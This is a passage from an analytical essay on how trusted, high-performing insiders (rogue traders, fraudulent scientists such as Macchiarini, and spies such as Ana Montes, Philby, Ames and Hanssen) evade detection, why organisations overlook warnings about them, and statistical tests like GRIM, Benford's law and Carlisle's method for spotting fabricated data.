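Rogue traders such as Rusnak and Kerviel had to keep replacing or cancelling false trades to stay hidden. No payment comes due on a fabricated measurement, so a scientist need not return to it unless someone questions the paper. Macchiarini's case is partly different, because his patients kept getting worse whatever he had written, but no procedure forced the journals to compare his articles with the patients' records.

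Checking with a source other than the researcher could have exposed some of these frauds. The schools could have said whether Stapel had collected any questionnaires, the hospital's records showed how the patients were doing, and a company could have said whether it had given data to Toner-Rodgers. A bank's back office routinely checks trades with the counterparty in this way, but nobody in science had the job of making such checks.

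Since the scandals, universities have paid more attention to data. The University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012) describes livelier debates about replication and data archives, and Dugan and Lahart report that MIT's economists have discussed scrutinising students' raw data. Checking raw data would help against someone like Schön, who had deleted his, but less against someone willing to invent a whole spreadsheet, because the author still controls the evidence. A file that the instrument saves directly to a shared archive is better evidence, and so is a letter from the company to the supervisor, provided the supervisor finds the company's address independently.

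Such checks take time, and nearly all of them would confirm honest work, so it makes more sense to reserve them for results that others will soon rely on heavily, such as a new operation or a finding that legislators are already citing. A second person could repeat one key measurement, or a doctor from outside the surgical team could report how the patients are doing a year later.

Outsiders can check scientific results more easily than a bank's trades, because trading records are private but anyone can read published papers and compare their figures. Schön's repeated curves, for example, appeared in papers that any physicist could read.

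## Spies who did their official jobs well

Other physicists could find Schön's fraud in his papers, but a spy's official work may contain nothing false. Ana Montes wrote about Cuba for the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies intelligence to the American military. Her superiors praised her reports for most of the 16 years she spent passing secrets to Cuba. They already knew she was a good analyst, and checking her reports would have tested her skill but not her loyalty.

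She resembles the contractor who copies the house keys. But unlike the contractor, who gets the same keys however well he works, she could gain access to more secrets by doing her job well, because good analysts get better assignments.

Selecting people by performance can lower or raise the share of spies among those with access to the most important secrets. Suppose an agency has 10,000 staff, 100 of them disloyal, and gives its 1,000 best performers access to its most secret programmes. If spies perform like everyone else, about 10 of them get in and make up 1% of the group. If a double life distracts them and only two get in, the share falls to 0.2%. But if half of them work hard enough to be chosen, the share is 5%, five times that in the whole agency. The known cases include both spies who were distracted and spies who worked hard enough to be chosen.

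### Ana Montes's two careers

Montes was already working for Cuba when she joined the DIA. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) attributes her decision to spy partly to hostility towards American policy in Latin America, especially support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. In 1984 she was a paralegal at the Justice Department and had been studying at Johns Hopkins University, where a fellow student put her in touch with a Cuban intelligence officer. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) identifies the student as Marta Velazquez, whom American prosecutors later charged and who now lives in Sweden. That December, over dinner in New York, Montes agreed to help Cuba, and in March 1985 she secretly travelled there.

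Ana Montes had access only to narrow, mostly historical secrets at the Justice Department, so she looked for a job that would give her access to more valuable ones. She started at the Defense Intelligence Agency in September 1985. After her arrest, she insisted that the Cubans had not told her to apply there, although her own lawyer had said in plea negotiations that they had told her to apply and helped with the application.

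She got her first important access because the DIA had too few analysts working on Central America and wanted to use all of them, not because she had excelled. In February 1986 it let her see sensitive compartmented information, which agencies restrict more tightly than ordinary top secret material. Her supervisor had not yet written her first appraisal, and when he did, he noted that she had not had the chance to show what she could do.

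Montes won promotions in 1986, 1987 and 1988. Her managers said they gave her the tough jobs. George Tenet, then the second most senior official in American intelligence, presented her with a National Intelligence Certificate of Distinction, one of the highest awards for an intelligence officer. The citation praised her "strong sense of Intelligence Community responsibility".

But after 1988 she went more than ten years without another promotion. Her access kept growing anyway, because it depended on which subjects she covered and who wanted her help. She began covering Nicaragua full time in 1990, and in February 1993 she got the Cuba portfolio she had been seeking. In 1996, after Cuban fighters shot down two aircraft flown by an exile group from Florida, the Pentagon called her in to advise its crisis team for about two weeks. Between 1997 and 2000 she gained access to at least four more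 restricted programmes. Her good work did bring her access to more secrets, but for most of her career this happened without promotion.

Her reputation was also more mixed than her awards suggest. Many Defense Department officials called her "Ms. Cuba", some of them grudgingly, but analysts and managers in other departments did not rate her as highly. Some colleagues found her cold. At office birthday parties she fidgeted and left as soon as she could to get back to work.

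### Stealing by remembering

Montes decided early on never to take a classified document out of the building, because guards searched bags at random and documents leave a trail. She memorised what she read and later wrote it down or passed it on in conversation. Every two or three weeks she met a Cuban handler, usually in a restaurant near a Washington Metro station. She believed the DIA could trace what she did on her computer, so she searched only for subjects she could explain as part of her job.

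Montes did photograph one set of official papers for the Cubans, her own security file, which she had obtained from the DIA through a Privacy Act request in 1992. According to Montes, the Cubans were less interested in the contents than in learning that an American official could ask for such a file.

With these precautions, most of the theft looked exactly like her job, because a diligent Cuba analyst reads and remembers everything she can about Cuba. A process check of her computer searches or printed documents would have shown only normal work. Only her meetings and messages differed from a loyal analyst's, and those took place outside work.

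The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General gives the DIA's computer security some credit, because warnings about monitoring may have deterred Montes from downloading documents. This is plausible, and having to rely on memory probably limited how much she could pass on. She also had reasons other than fear of monitoring to stay within her own field. She had told the Cubans that she would report only on countries she cared about and would not seek secrets outside her work. And whenever the DIA or another agency added a programme to her official duties, she could read more without having to explain why.

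### Whether she slanted her analysis

Checking Montes's reports might have exposed her if she had also distorted them to favour Cuba. She said she tried hard not to say or write anything the available intelligence could not support. Her plea agreement required her to tell the truth, but she also plainly wanted to be seen as a person of principle, so her claim is weak evidence. Some people outside the Defense Department found her emotional and unyielding about Latin America, which could reflect bias or just strong opinions. In 1996 a coworker suspected that she was involved in a Cuban effort to influence American public opinion, but a DIA investigator could not confirm the suspicion.

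She had motives both to mislead and to be accurate. Persuading Washington that Cuba was harmless would have helped the government she admired. But a colleague could notice an unsupported claim, and she needed her colleagues' trust to remain useful to Cuba.

Montes could also have slanted her work without writing anything false. Suppose an analyst has ten reliable reports about the Cuban military, six alarming and four reassuring. If she builds her summary around the four reassuring ones, each sentence will match its source. To detect the slant, a manager would have to give the same ten reports to a second analyst and compare the two summaries. Even then, a difference wouldn't prove slant, because honest analysts often disagree about what matters. So Montes's account of her method could be accurate even if she slanted her work.

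### Kim Philby and a job that conflicted with his loyalty

Kim Philby could not separate his two roles as neatly. He agreed to work for Soviet intelligence in 1934 and joined MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, in 1940. He made his name there in wartime counter-intelligence against Germany. In 1944 MI6 put him in charge of a new section working against the Soviet Union, and in 1949 it sent him to Washington as its liaison with the CIA and the FBI. Some colleagues thought he might one day run the service.

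Philby's wartime record showed that he was able, but it was almost no evidence of whether he would be loyal to Britain against Moscow. From June 1941 Britain and the Soviet Union were fighting the same enemy, so he could serve both by doing his job well. A German spy who secretly worked for Britain would have harmed Britain by warning Berlin of a convoy in time to sink it, but Philby's good work for MI6 sacrificed nothing that Moscow valued. MI6 then relied on that record when it gave him a post where the two loyalties conflicted.

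In that post, doing the job properly would have harmed the Soviet Union. In 1945 Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet official in Istanbul, offered to identify Soviet agents in Britain. MI6 gave the case to Philby, who warned Moscow, and Soviet officers took Volkov away before the British could question him.

This was bad official work, so in principle an output check could have caught it. But defections and other secret operations often fail without treachery. Suppose six in ten operations fail under an honest head of section and eight in ten fail under a disloyal one. Five failures in a row would be only about four times as likely under the disloyal head, which would raise a 1% suspicion of disloyalty to about 4%. Few organisations would accuse a respected officer on that basis.

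Philby fell under suspicion in 1951, when two fellow spies, Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, fled to the Soviet Union. He had to leave MI6, although some of his old colleagues went on defending him. It is hard to say how much of that support he owed to his work and how much to his background, since he had been to Westminster School and Cambridge and seemed to be one of them. He fled to Moscow in 1963.

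### Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, spied for Moscow from the spring of 1985 until his arrest in February 1994. At least ten people secretly helping the CIA or the FBI died because he exposed them.

Aldrich Ames was plainly not a model CIA employee. He was frequently drunk on the job, once went to hospital for alcoholism and failed to file required reports on his professional activities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Who Is Minding the Spyhouse?* (1994), a commentary on the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). The commentary accuses the CIA of ignoring growing evidence of a traitor. The Los Angeles Times' *House Panel Sharply Rebukes CIA in Ames Case* (1994) reported that a House committee also blamed management failures for letting him continue. Ames didn't need to impress anyone, because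 his job already gave him what Moscow wanted most, the identities of people who were betraying it.

Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied for longer. He began in November 1979, three years after joining, and continued intermittently until his arrest in February 2001, two months before he would have had to retire. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General says that he compromised important military secrets and dozens of human sources, at least three of whom were executed.

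Hanssen's standing at work is harder to judge than Montes's or Ames's. He rose to supervisory special agent, so his record can't have been disastrous. But the Defense Department's review of Montes says that she, unlike Ames and Hanssen, was not driven by greed, recklessness or "frustration over poor work", and it doesn't say which of these applied to which man. It also says that all three had poor interpersonal skills, a dour manner and a sense of intellectual superiority. Those traits are too common for an agency to investigate everyone who has them.

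Two other circumstances, which had little to do with his job performance, probably helped Hanssen avoid detection. He spied in three separate periods, 1979–81, 1985–91 and 1999–2001, so for about 12 of the 21 years he was producing little new evidence. When the FBI looked for the spy, it concentrated on a suspect at the CIA.

Harold James Nicholson's case shows that a spy with a good reputation can still be caught within a few years. According to Herbig, he headed a CIA station, the agency's office in a foreign country, and later became a valued trainer of young officers. Teaching gave him unusually damaging access, and he sold Russia the names and assignments of all the trainees he had worked with. He began spying in June 1994, and the FBI arrested him in November 1996.

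### What 209 cases show about access and motive

Herbig's study is the fourth in a series by the Defense Department's personnel-security research centre, which set up a database after the arrest of the Navy spy John Walker in 1985. The study covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences and groups them by when they began. Most passed or tried to pass national defence secrets to a foreign government, but some leaked to the press or broke export laws.

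The table gives the percentage of each group that held each level of security clearance when they began spying.

| Clearance | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret, with compartmented access | 15% | 15% | 21% |
| Top secret | 41% | 27% | 18% |
| Secret | 18% | 22% | 17% |
| Confidential | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| None | 18% | 28% | 43% |
| Unknown | 7% | 4% | 1% |

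Across the whole period, 95 of the 209 held a top secret clearance or higher, which fits the idea that access matters. Access doesn't require seniority, though. Of the 35 uniformed spies from the 1980s, 28 held junior or middle enlisted ranks. Walker was a radioman who worked with the Navy's codes, and he betrayed them for 20 years. The work in a post like his gives access to important secrets, whether or not the person doing it is outstanding.

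The 62 people without a clearance are less of an exception than they seem. Twenty-one had an accomplice with access, ten relied on what they remembered from earlier jobs, and five stole classified material. Sixteen passed only unclassified information, which can still be a crime if, for example, the person is secretly a foreign government's agent.

Spies have also been starting later in life. About a quarter of each of the first two groups were 40 or older when they began, compared with just over half of the most recent group. This is a problem for anyone who treats long service as proof of loyalty. Montes and Philby were disloyal before their intelligence careers began, so their good records were misleading from the start. Someone who starts spying at 45 after a bitter divorce may have served honestly for 20 years, but that record can't be used to predict a decision he hasn't yet made. Starting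 age is only a rough guide to length of service, though, because some people join late, and the workforce may also have aged.

Money was a motive for 41% of the first group, 45% of the second and 28% of the third, where divided loyalties came next at 22%. Motive matters for detection because a paid spy may have unexplained wealth. Ames received up to $2.5 million and Hanssen more than $600,000, but investigators found no credible evidence that Montes took comparable sums. She lived modestly and said she would have refused payment.

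In the most recent group, 68% received no money, but this doesn't show that they spied out of idealism. A quarter of that group never passed anything on, and some of them had certainly hoped to be paid. In 2012, for instance, Robert Hoffman, a recently retired Navy submariner who wanted money and excitement, prepared secrets from memory for what he thought was Russian intelligence but was actually the FBI.

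Like the ACFE survey of fraud, Herbig's study has no comparison group, so it can't show that a 45-year-old with a top secret clearance is more likely to spy than anyone else. Its tables on the spies' backgrounds and jobs show that access is common among spies, but they don't record how well the spies performed, so they can't show whether talent is also common.

### How far excellence explains survival

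Montes's excellent work widened what she could read and gave her superiors a reason to trust her, which is the best argument that excellence helps a spy. But she might have lasted just as long with average reviews. She left little evidence because she took no documents, stayed within her official subject and had no suspicious income, and an average Cuba analyst could have taken the same precautions.

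Montes was also intelligent, patient and careful about details, and these traits may have made her both a good analyst of the Cuban military and hard to catch. If so, good analysts would tend to last longer as spies even in an agency that didn't trust people more for good work. Her case doesn't show how much these traits protected her and how much her reputation did.

Comparing individual spies doesn't support the theory that a good reputation at work helps a spy last longer. Nicholson was a valued trainer and lasted less than two and a half years as a spy, while Ames was often drunk at work and lasted almost nine. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for about 30 years, though Gwendolyn never had her own access to secrets. The long-lasting spies shared a way to reach secrets and an employer that failed to see, or failed to act on, what they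 were doing outside their official work.

These cases are few, and in all of them the spy was exposed. One counter-intelligence official told the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, "We only really catch the dumb spies", and said that catching Montes had been luck. Other officials made similar remarks. Because it took 16 years to find Montes, these officials have an interest in believing that she was exceptionally clever, but they could still be right. If the most capable spies are never caught, the known cases understate how much ability helps spies avoid detection.

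The evidence so far suggests that outstanding work affects how much a spy can steal more than how long the spy goes undetected. This is only a tendency, since Ames did enormous harm without doing outstanding work. The agencies could test the idea better than outsiders because they should still have many of the appraisals of the people in Herbig's database. They could compare how long well-rated and poorly rated spies went undetected in jobs with similar access. If the times were about equal, a good appraisal probably gave a spy little protection.

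## Why organisations overlook warnings about their stars

Several people in the earlier cases attracted warnings long before anyone exposed them. A coworker suspected Ana Montes in 1996, the back office at Allfirst complained about John Rusnak in 1999, and control staff at Société Générale kept querying Jérôme Kerviel's trades. A manager may think too highly of a successful employee to believe such a warning. Or the manager may believe it but feel that the employee has earned some leniency, share in the money the employee brings in, or fear that awkward questions will drive the employee away. An organisation may also overlook a warning because nobody is paying attention, regardless of how successful the employee is.

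### Good impressions that spread

The halo effect is the tendency to let a good impression of one quality raise the rating of unrelated qualities. Thorndike (1920) found signs of it in the ratings that army officers gave their subordinates. Officers had emphatic instructions to rate physical qualities, intelligence, leadership and character independently. Yet in one officer's ratings of 137 aviation cadets, intelligence had a correlation of 0.51 with physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. (A correlation of 0 means two ratings are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step.) Thorndike concluded that officers tended to think of a man as rather good or rather inferior in general, and let this feeling affect every rating.

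The link between intelligence and character matters most here because it suggests that the officer treated ability as a sign of good character. But the correlation doesn't prove that he was wrong, since the cleverer cadets may really have had better characters. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) raise this objection to all studies that only correlate ratings, and describe an experiment designed to avoid it.

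In one experiment, 118 students at the University of Michigan watched a seven-minute interview with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a strong accent. Half saw him act warm and respectful towards his students, while the rest saw him act cold and distrustful, saying for example that he gave weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. The students then rated how much they would like him, and how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

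Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the first group liked his accent, but the great majority of the second group disliked it. He might have smiled more when acting warm, so Nisbett and Wilson showed both interviews without sound to another 34 students. These students rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions, which suggests the difference came from what he said.

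The students didn't notice the effect. When Nisbett and Wilson asked some of them whether liking or disliking the instructor had influenced their other ratings, most said it hadn't. Students who saw the cold version believed the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. If managers are like these students, asking them whether they are biased towards a star will reveal little.

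The experiment was about charm and accents, so it doesn't directly show that good results make a person seem honest. But the students could see and hear what they were rating, and their general impression still changed their judgment. A general impression may have more influence on a manager, who can rarely observe an employee's honesty. Nisbett and Wilson note that people often assume good things about the qualities they can't see in someone they like.

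Psychologists disagree about how much the effect matters in real appraisals. *Procedures in Employment Psychology*, an early textbook, treats freedom from halo as one standard for comparing rating methods. The later review *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* calls every main element of the traditional account wrong or problematic, including the beliefs that halo errors are common and harmful. Researchers usually can't separate a false halo from a true one, in which good qualities really go together. So the experiment shows that halos can happen, but it doesn't measure how many frauds they have protected.

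According to Promontory Financial Group, Rusnak's supervisor, Bob Ray, praised his teamwork and interpersonal skills in appraisals, though many people in the back office found Rusnak arrogant and abusive. Ray had reprimanded him more than once for how he treated them. The appraisals resemble a halo effect, but that doesn't easily explain why Ray praised him when he knew about the behaviour.

### Leniency that people earn

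The psychologist Edwin Hollander offered an account that fits better in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* (1958). He argued that members of a group earn a kind of credit with one another by being good at the group's task and keeping to its expectations, and spend it when they break a rule. The group punishes a member only when the credit has run out. A newcomer who skips a meeting gets a reprimand, but colleagues may not even mention it when someone who has brought in most of the year's customers does the same.

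Under the halo effect, colleagues don't see a fault or don't believe in it, whereas in Hollander's account they see it and let it pass. Better evidence might change the mind of a manager who missed or doubted the fault. If the manager already knows about it and has decided to allow it, the organisation needs a rule that takes the decision away from the manager.

Hollander was writing about ordinary nonconformity, so the theory covers rudeness and skipped procedures better than theft. Few bankers would knowingly let a colleague invent trades as a reward for past profits. But small exemptions can hide large offences. Ray tried to have the risk-assessment staff send him all their questions about Rusnak's trading instead of asking Rusnak. This may have seemed a minor favour to a trader who disliked interruptions, but it also kept the people who checked the trades away from the person faking them.

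Organisations sometimes give employees a second chance even after fraud. In the ACFE survey, about 14% of perpetrators had previously been punished or dismissed for fraud. In roughly two-thirds of those cases, or about 9% of all perpetrators, the victim organisation had itself imposed some or all of the punishment. The survey doesn't cover how good these people were at their jobs, so some organisations may have kept them for other reasons, such as a shortage of staff or weak evidence the first time.

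### Money, and the threat to leave

Employers have a financial reason to keep productive workers, including those who misbehave. *Toxic Workers* (2015), by Michael Housman and Dylan Minor, uses data on more than 50,000 employees at 11 companies. They counted a worker as toxic if the company later dismissed them for serious misconduct, such as theft, fraud, violence or sexual harassment. On average, these workers got through more work than their colleagues, and Housman and Minor suggest that this helps explain how they kept their jobs for as long as they did.

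Another possible reason for the difference is that some of these workers were fast because they broke rules that slowed everyone else down. Because the companies eventually dismissed all of them, the comparison also leaves out anyone whose output was so valuable that managers never acted. If there were many such people, the link between productivity and misconduct is stronger than the study shows.

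Keeping a productive offender can cost a company more than it gains, even without a disaster. Housman and Minor estimate that avoiding a toxic worker saves about $12,500, not counting lawsuits and fines, while hiring someone in the top 1% adds about $5,300 in output. But the manager who would have to find a replacement may notice the lost output within a month, while legal costs come years later from another department's budget.

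Employers of American financial advisers punish misconduct, but many offenders stay in the business. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) studied all registered advisers from 2005 to 2015 in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*. About half of those with new misconduct lost their jobs, and 44% of these found another job in the industry within a year. Advisers with past misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct.

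These figures don't show that employers kept the offenders for their revenue. Some of the misconduct was customer complaints that ended in a settlement, and in those cases an employer might think the adviser had done nothing wrong. The firms that hired offenders also tended to already employ more people with misconduct records, so some of these firms may have had low standards for everyone.

A manager's own pay is a more direct reason to avoid asking questions. At Barings, Nick Leeson's unquestioned profits helped fill the bank's bonus pool. This motive was weaker at Allfirst, because the bonuses of Rusnak's superiors depended on the whole bank's profits and his trading was a small part of those.

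They did worry about losing him. On 1 February 2002, a back-office manager insisted on confirming some of Rusnak's options by telephone. Rusnak became angry. He said he was making money for the bank, and that the back office would drive him to quit if it kept questioning everything he did. Then he walked out of the building. Ray agreed that Rusnak's paperwork looked odd, but warned that if Rusnak left, the loss of his profits would force job cuts in the back office. Ten minutes later Rusnak came back and apologised for leaving, but repeated his threat to quit.

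Ray's warning was defensible if one believed the bank's figures. Rusnak's bonus was 30% of any net trading profit above five times his salary. For 2001 he was due $220,456 on a salary of $112,000, so the bank must have credited him with a profit of about $1.3 million. Suppose a manager saw a 10% chance that the phone calls would make Rusnak quit and a 1% chance that his trades were fake. The expected cost of calling would be $130,000 for the first year. If the manager assumed that a fraud could cost no more than Rusnak's official monthly loss limit of $200,000, the expected benefit would be only $2,000. Using the actual loss of $691 million, the expected benefit would be $6.9 million.

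A manager who doesn't admire a star can still overlook a warning about them by underestimating how much money they could lose. This mistake is especially easy to make when the star has supplied the risk figures, as Rusnak had.

Intimidation also makes checking riskier for colleagues. ACFE reports that 11% of perpetrators bullied or intimidated people, and that their frauds lasted a median of at least 18 months, compared with 12 months for all cases. Frightened colleagues may have kept quiet, though bullies may also tend to hold senior posts where fraud is harder to detect.

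### The doctors who reported Macchiarini

In 2014, four doctors at Karolinska Institutet who knew Paolo Macchiarini's patients complained about his windpipe papers after comparing them with the patients' medical records. The doctors then faced accusations that they had breached the patients' privacy by reading those records.

Bengt Gerdin, who upheld their complaint in May 2015, was a retired professor of surgery from Uppsala University. Karolinska itself had chosen him as the outside expert. Macchiarini disputed his findings and sent Karolinska more material. In August its vice-chancellor, Anders Hamsten, overruled Gerdin, finding that Macchiarini had been careless in some respects but had not committed misconduct.

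In January 2016 Swedish public television broadcast *Experimenten*, a documentary series by Bosse Lindquist about what had happened to several patients. That month, *Vanity Fair* reported that Macchiarini had lied to a woman he had promised to marry and had made false claims on his CV. Within weeks the university said it had lost confidence in him. Hamsten resigned in February, admitting that he had misjudged the case, and the university dismissed Macchiarini in March. It also reopened the investigation, which led to the findings of misconduct. An outside inquiry led by Sten Heckscher, a former senior judge, found that the university had hired Macchiarini in 2010 despite very negative references.

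When the university cleared Macchiarini in August 2015, it had already received the complaint, paid an expert to examine it and read the expert's answer, so neglect can't explain the decision. The university had recruited Macchiarini as a pioneer, and admitting that his papers were false would have raised questions about why it had hired him and why the hospital had let him operate. Admiration and self-interest both gave it reason to clear him, and the public record doesn't show which mattered more.

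Hamsten may also have made an honest mistake. A finding of misconduct can end a career, so a university should hear the accused person's reply, and Macchiarini replied after Gerdin had submitted his report. But the dispute was largely about what was in the medical records, so the university could have sent the reply to Gerdin or asked a second outside surgeon to compare the papers with the records.

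### Punishment after discovery

If organisations protect their most valued people, they might also punish them more lightly once the facts are clear. The ACFE survey seems to support this.

| Position of the perpetrator | Dismissed | No punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Owner or executive | 52% | 12% |
| Manager | 68% | 2% |
| Employee | 75% | 2% |

Owners and executives received no punishment six times as often as the others, although their frauds typically cost far more. But the survey puts owners and executives in one category, and owners are unlikely to dismiss themselves. Executives may also more often resign or negotiate a settlement before they can be dismissed, which would lower their dismissal rate without meaning that they escaped consequences. The figures show that organisations punish powerful people more lightly, but some of those people may have been poor at their jobs.

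High status can also make punishment harsher. In 2009 the *Daily Telegraph* published leaked details of the expenses that British members of parliament had claimed. Scott Graffin and colleagues (2013) found in *Falls from Grace and the Hazards of High Status* that high-status members were no more likely than others to have made improper claims, but those who had received more press attention and were more likely to leave Parliament. In experiments by Alison Fragale and colleagues (2009), people recommended harsher punishment for a high-status wrongdoer than for a low-status one, partly because they thought the high-status person had acted more deliberately.

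Whether status protects or hurts someone accused of wrongdoing may depend more on who decides the case than on how plain the guilt is. The fraud survey includes only cases in which the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible, so it doesn't fit the idea that status protects people until their guilt is plain and hurts them afterwards. Voters and journalists had no stake in keeping a particular member of parliament, and the evidence was in the newspapers. An employer can often settle the matter in private, and has reasons to. Among the organisations in the survey that didn't refer a fraud to law enforcement, 35% gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. Similarly, the university cleared Macchiarini when the dispute was largely internal and dismissed him after millions of people could see the patients on television.

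### Was Rusnak a star?

AIB's chief executive, Michael Buckley, said that Rusnak was not a star trader. Buckley had reason to play down how much the bank admired Rusnak, but the figures support his claim. Allfirst budgeted for only $1 million to $2 million a year from all its currency trading. Rusnak earned no bonus in 1997, and his total pay in each of the next three years was between $186,000 and $232,000, which is modest for a trader.

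Some people thought well of John Rusnak. Allfirst promoted him to managing director in June 2001, and brokers who wanted his business took him on golf trips and gave him Super Bowl tickets. The treasurer, David Cronin, believed Rusnak had good character. The two men lived in the same town, went to church together and served on the same school board. Promontory Financial Group concluded that this belief made Cronin less inclined to scrutinise Rusnak. This may well have been a halo effect, but it came more from their contact at church and on the school board than from brilliant trading.

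Most of the failures at Allfirst can be explained without the halo effect. Ray was a former bond trader who knew little about currencies. When the manager between him and Rusnak left in 1999, Ray decided not to hire a replacement, partly to save money, and supervised Rusnak himself, though not much more closely than before. Cronin understood currency trading but concentrated on interest rates. Only two people assessed risk for all of Allfirst.

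Rusnak's trades once exposed the bank to $186 million of credit risk with UBS, although the limit was $100 million. Staff recorded the breach as "trader error". The middle office and the credit department each thought the other was responsible for investigating such breaches, so neither did. They would probably have failed to investigate whatever the trader's reputation.

Outside warnings met a similar response. In May 2001 someone in the market told AIB that Allfirst was trading currencies very heavily. Buckley telephoned Cronin, who said that daily turnover averaged $159 million and that nothing unusual had happened. AIB was satisfied. From mid-June Cronin received daily reports of Rusnak's trading. On some days they showed turnover of nearly $4 billion. He could have compared them with the figure he had given Buckley a few weeks earlier, but there is no sign that he corrected that figure.

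AIB trusted that answer because it trusted Cronin. It had sent him to Baltimore in 1989 after he had run a much larger trading operation, and a former chief executive said his presence there gave AIB comfort. But even he was hardly a star by then. Allfirst's senior managers thought he lacked energy and commitment, and they had considered changing whom he reported to, but believed AIB would be displeased. AIB and Allfirst each thought the other was supervising him.

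Promontory Financial Group also calls Rusnak "unusually clever and devious", which would make the failure more excusable. Some of his methods were clever, but others were crude. He sometimes left the same false after-hours trade in the risk calculation for three days in a row, and nobody noticed.

Admiration is a good explanation when someone with authority understood a warning and dismissed it because of whom it concerned. Karolinska's decision to clear Macchiarini is the closest example, though self-interest may have been just as important. Neglect is a better explanation when a warning reached nobody who understood it, or when each department left it to another. The UBS breach and Rita Crundwell's thefts in Dixon are clear examples. Dixon's finances looked bad, but the council still asked few questions.

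Misplaced trust and weak checks can occur in the same organisation. Cronin's good opinion of Rusnak probably made him less curious, but it doesn't explain why the auditors tested only one of Rusnak's options, or why the back office left so many unconfirmed. Cronin might have examined the trades himself if he had distrusted Rusnak from the start, though his opinion would hardly have mattered if the back office had confirmed every trade.

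## Statistical signs that results are fabricated or too good

Allfirst's managers could have asked to see John Rusnak's trades at any time. A reader of a scientific paper or an investor in a private fund usually has no such right and sees only the numbers the researcher or manager reports. Those numbers can still expose a fraud, because it is hard to invent data with the same statistical properties as real data.

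### Averages that cannot occur

Suppose 28 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and a paper reports an average answer of 5.19. The 28 answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 gives an average of 5.18 after rounding, and a total of 146 gives 5.21. No total gives 5.19, so something in the paper is wrong.

The GRIM test checks whether a reported average is possible, given the number of answers and the fact that every answer is a whole number. Nick Brown and James Heathers gave it the name, which is short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". With 28 answers, an average rounded to two decimals can have only 28 of the 100 possible endings, so one that someone made up at random has a 72% chance of failing. With 100 answers or more, every ending is possible and the test can't detect anything.

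A failed test doesn't show that anybody lied. If one of the 28 people skipped the question, the researcher may have correctly calculated 140/27, which is 5.19, and forgotten to mention the missing answer. If each person answered four questions and the researcher averaged all 112 answers, 581/112 also gives 5.19. People sometimes apply the test to ages, where it can mislead because ages aren't always whole numbers.

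When Brown and Heathers tried the test on psychology articles in leading journals, about half of the 71 articles they could check contained at least one impossible average. Most of the researchers who reported one had probably made a typing error or failed to mention a detail, such as a missing answer, rather than invented data.

### Too many nines

In many collections of numbers, such as the populations of towns, far more begin with 1 than with 9. Benford's law gives the expected share for each first digit d:

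P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, the first digit is 1 in 30.1% of numbers, 2 in 17.6% and 9 in only 4.6%. Steady growth produces this pattern. A deposit that grows by 10% a year takes 7.3 years to go from $100 to $200, and its balance begins with 1 until it reaches $200. It begins with 9 for only 1.1 years, as it goes from $900 to $1,000.

An auditor with 1,000 invoices would therefore expect about 301 amounts that begin with 1 and 46 that begin with 9. The auditor can then calculate how likely a given departure from those counts is to occur by chance. Someone who invents amounts may spread the first digits too evenly.

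Benford's law works best for numbers that range from tens to hundreds of thousands, with no built-in minimum or maximum. It fails for the heights of adults in centimetres, nearly all of which begin with 1. It can also fail for honest invoices. If a company requires a manager's signature on purchases of $1,000 or more, staff will make a lot of purchases between $900 and $999. An excess of nines as first digits might mean that someone is splitting up large purchases to avoid the signature, or that the company's cleaner charges $950 a month, and the auditor has to read the invoices to find out which.

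### Trial groups that match too well

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance which patients receive a treatment. They publish a table comparing the groups' ages, weights and other characteristics at the start of the trial. The groups should differ slightly, because chance rarely produces a perfect match.

Suppose there are 50 patients in each group, and their weights have a standard deviation of 12 kg. The difference between the two average weights then has a standard deviation of

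12 × √(2/50) = 2.4 kg

The averages will agree to within 0.1 kg only about 3% of the time. One such match is unremarkable, but the chance that five unrelated measurements all match as closely, relative to how much they vary, is about one in 25 million.

The anaesthetist John Carlisle built on this idea with a method that looks for baseline characteristics that vary too little or too much between groups to be the result of chance (Retraction Watch, 2017). Each comparison gives a p-value, which here means the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large. In properly randomised trials, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. They cluster near 1 when the groups are too alike and near 0 when the groups are too different.

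Carlisle's work helped reveal that much of the research by Yoshitaka Fujii, another anaesthetist, was fraudulent. Using his 2012 method, Carlisle found that 117 of 158 Fujii trials had patterns with less than a 5% probability of occurring by chance, when only about 8 would be expected. By 2017, Fujii was top of Retraction Watch's list of scientists with the most retracted papers.

That method was imperfect, partly because it is inaccurate when papers round their averages. Two groups whose average weights differ by 0.4 kg may both appear in the table as 65 kg. A later analysis used computer simulations instead, and the count fell to 102, while the number of Fujii's trials with a probability below 1 in 100,000 fell from 24 to 12. The evidence against Fujii was still overwhelming, but for a researcher with a single odd trial, the choice of method could have determined whether they looked guilty.

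In 2017 Carlisle applied the approach to more than 5,000 trials in eight journals and flagged those with a probability below 1 in 10,000. He flagged 82 of the 5,015 trials that had not been retracted, when chance alone would have produced about one. Chance doesn't explain the excess, but typing errors could, as could researchers deliberately balancing the groups by age. Some measurements are also related. Groups that match on height tend to match on weight too, so two matches may be little more surprising than one. The method flagged only 8 of 72 trials that journals had already retracted, and 7 of the 8 were Fujii's, though some of the 64 it didn't flag may have had sound baseline tables and faults elsewhere.

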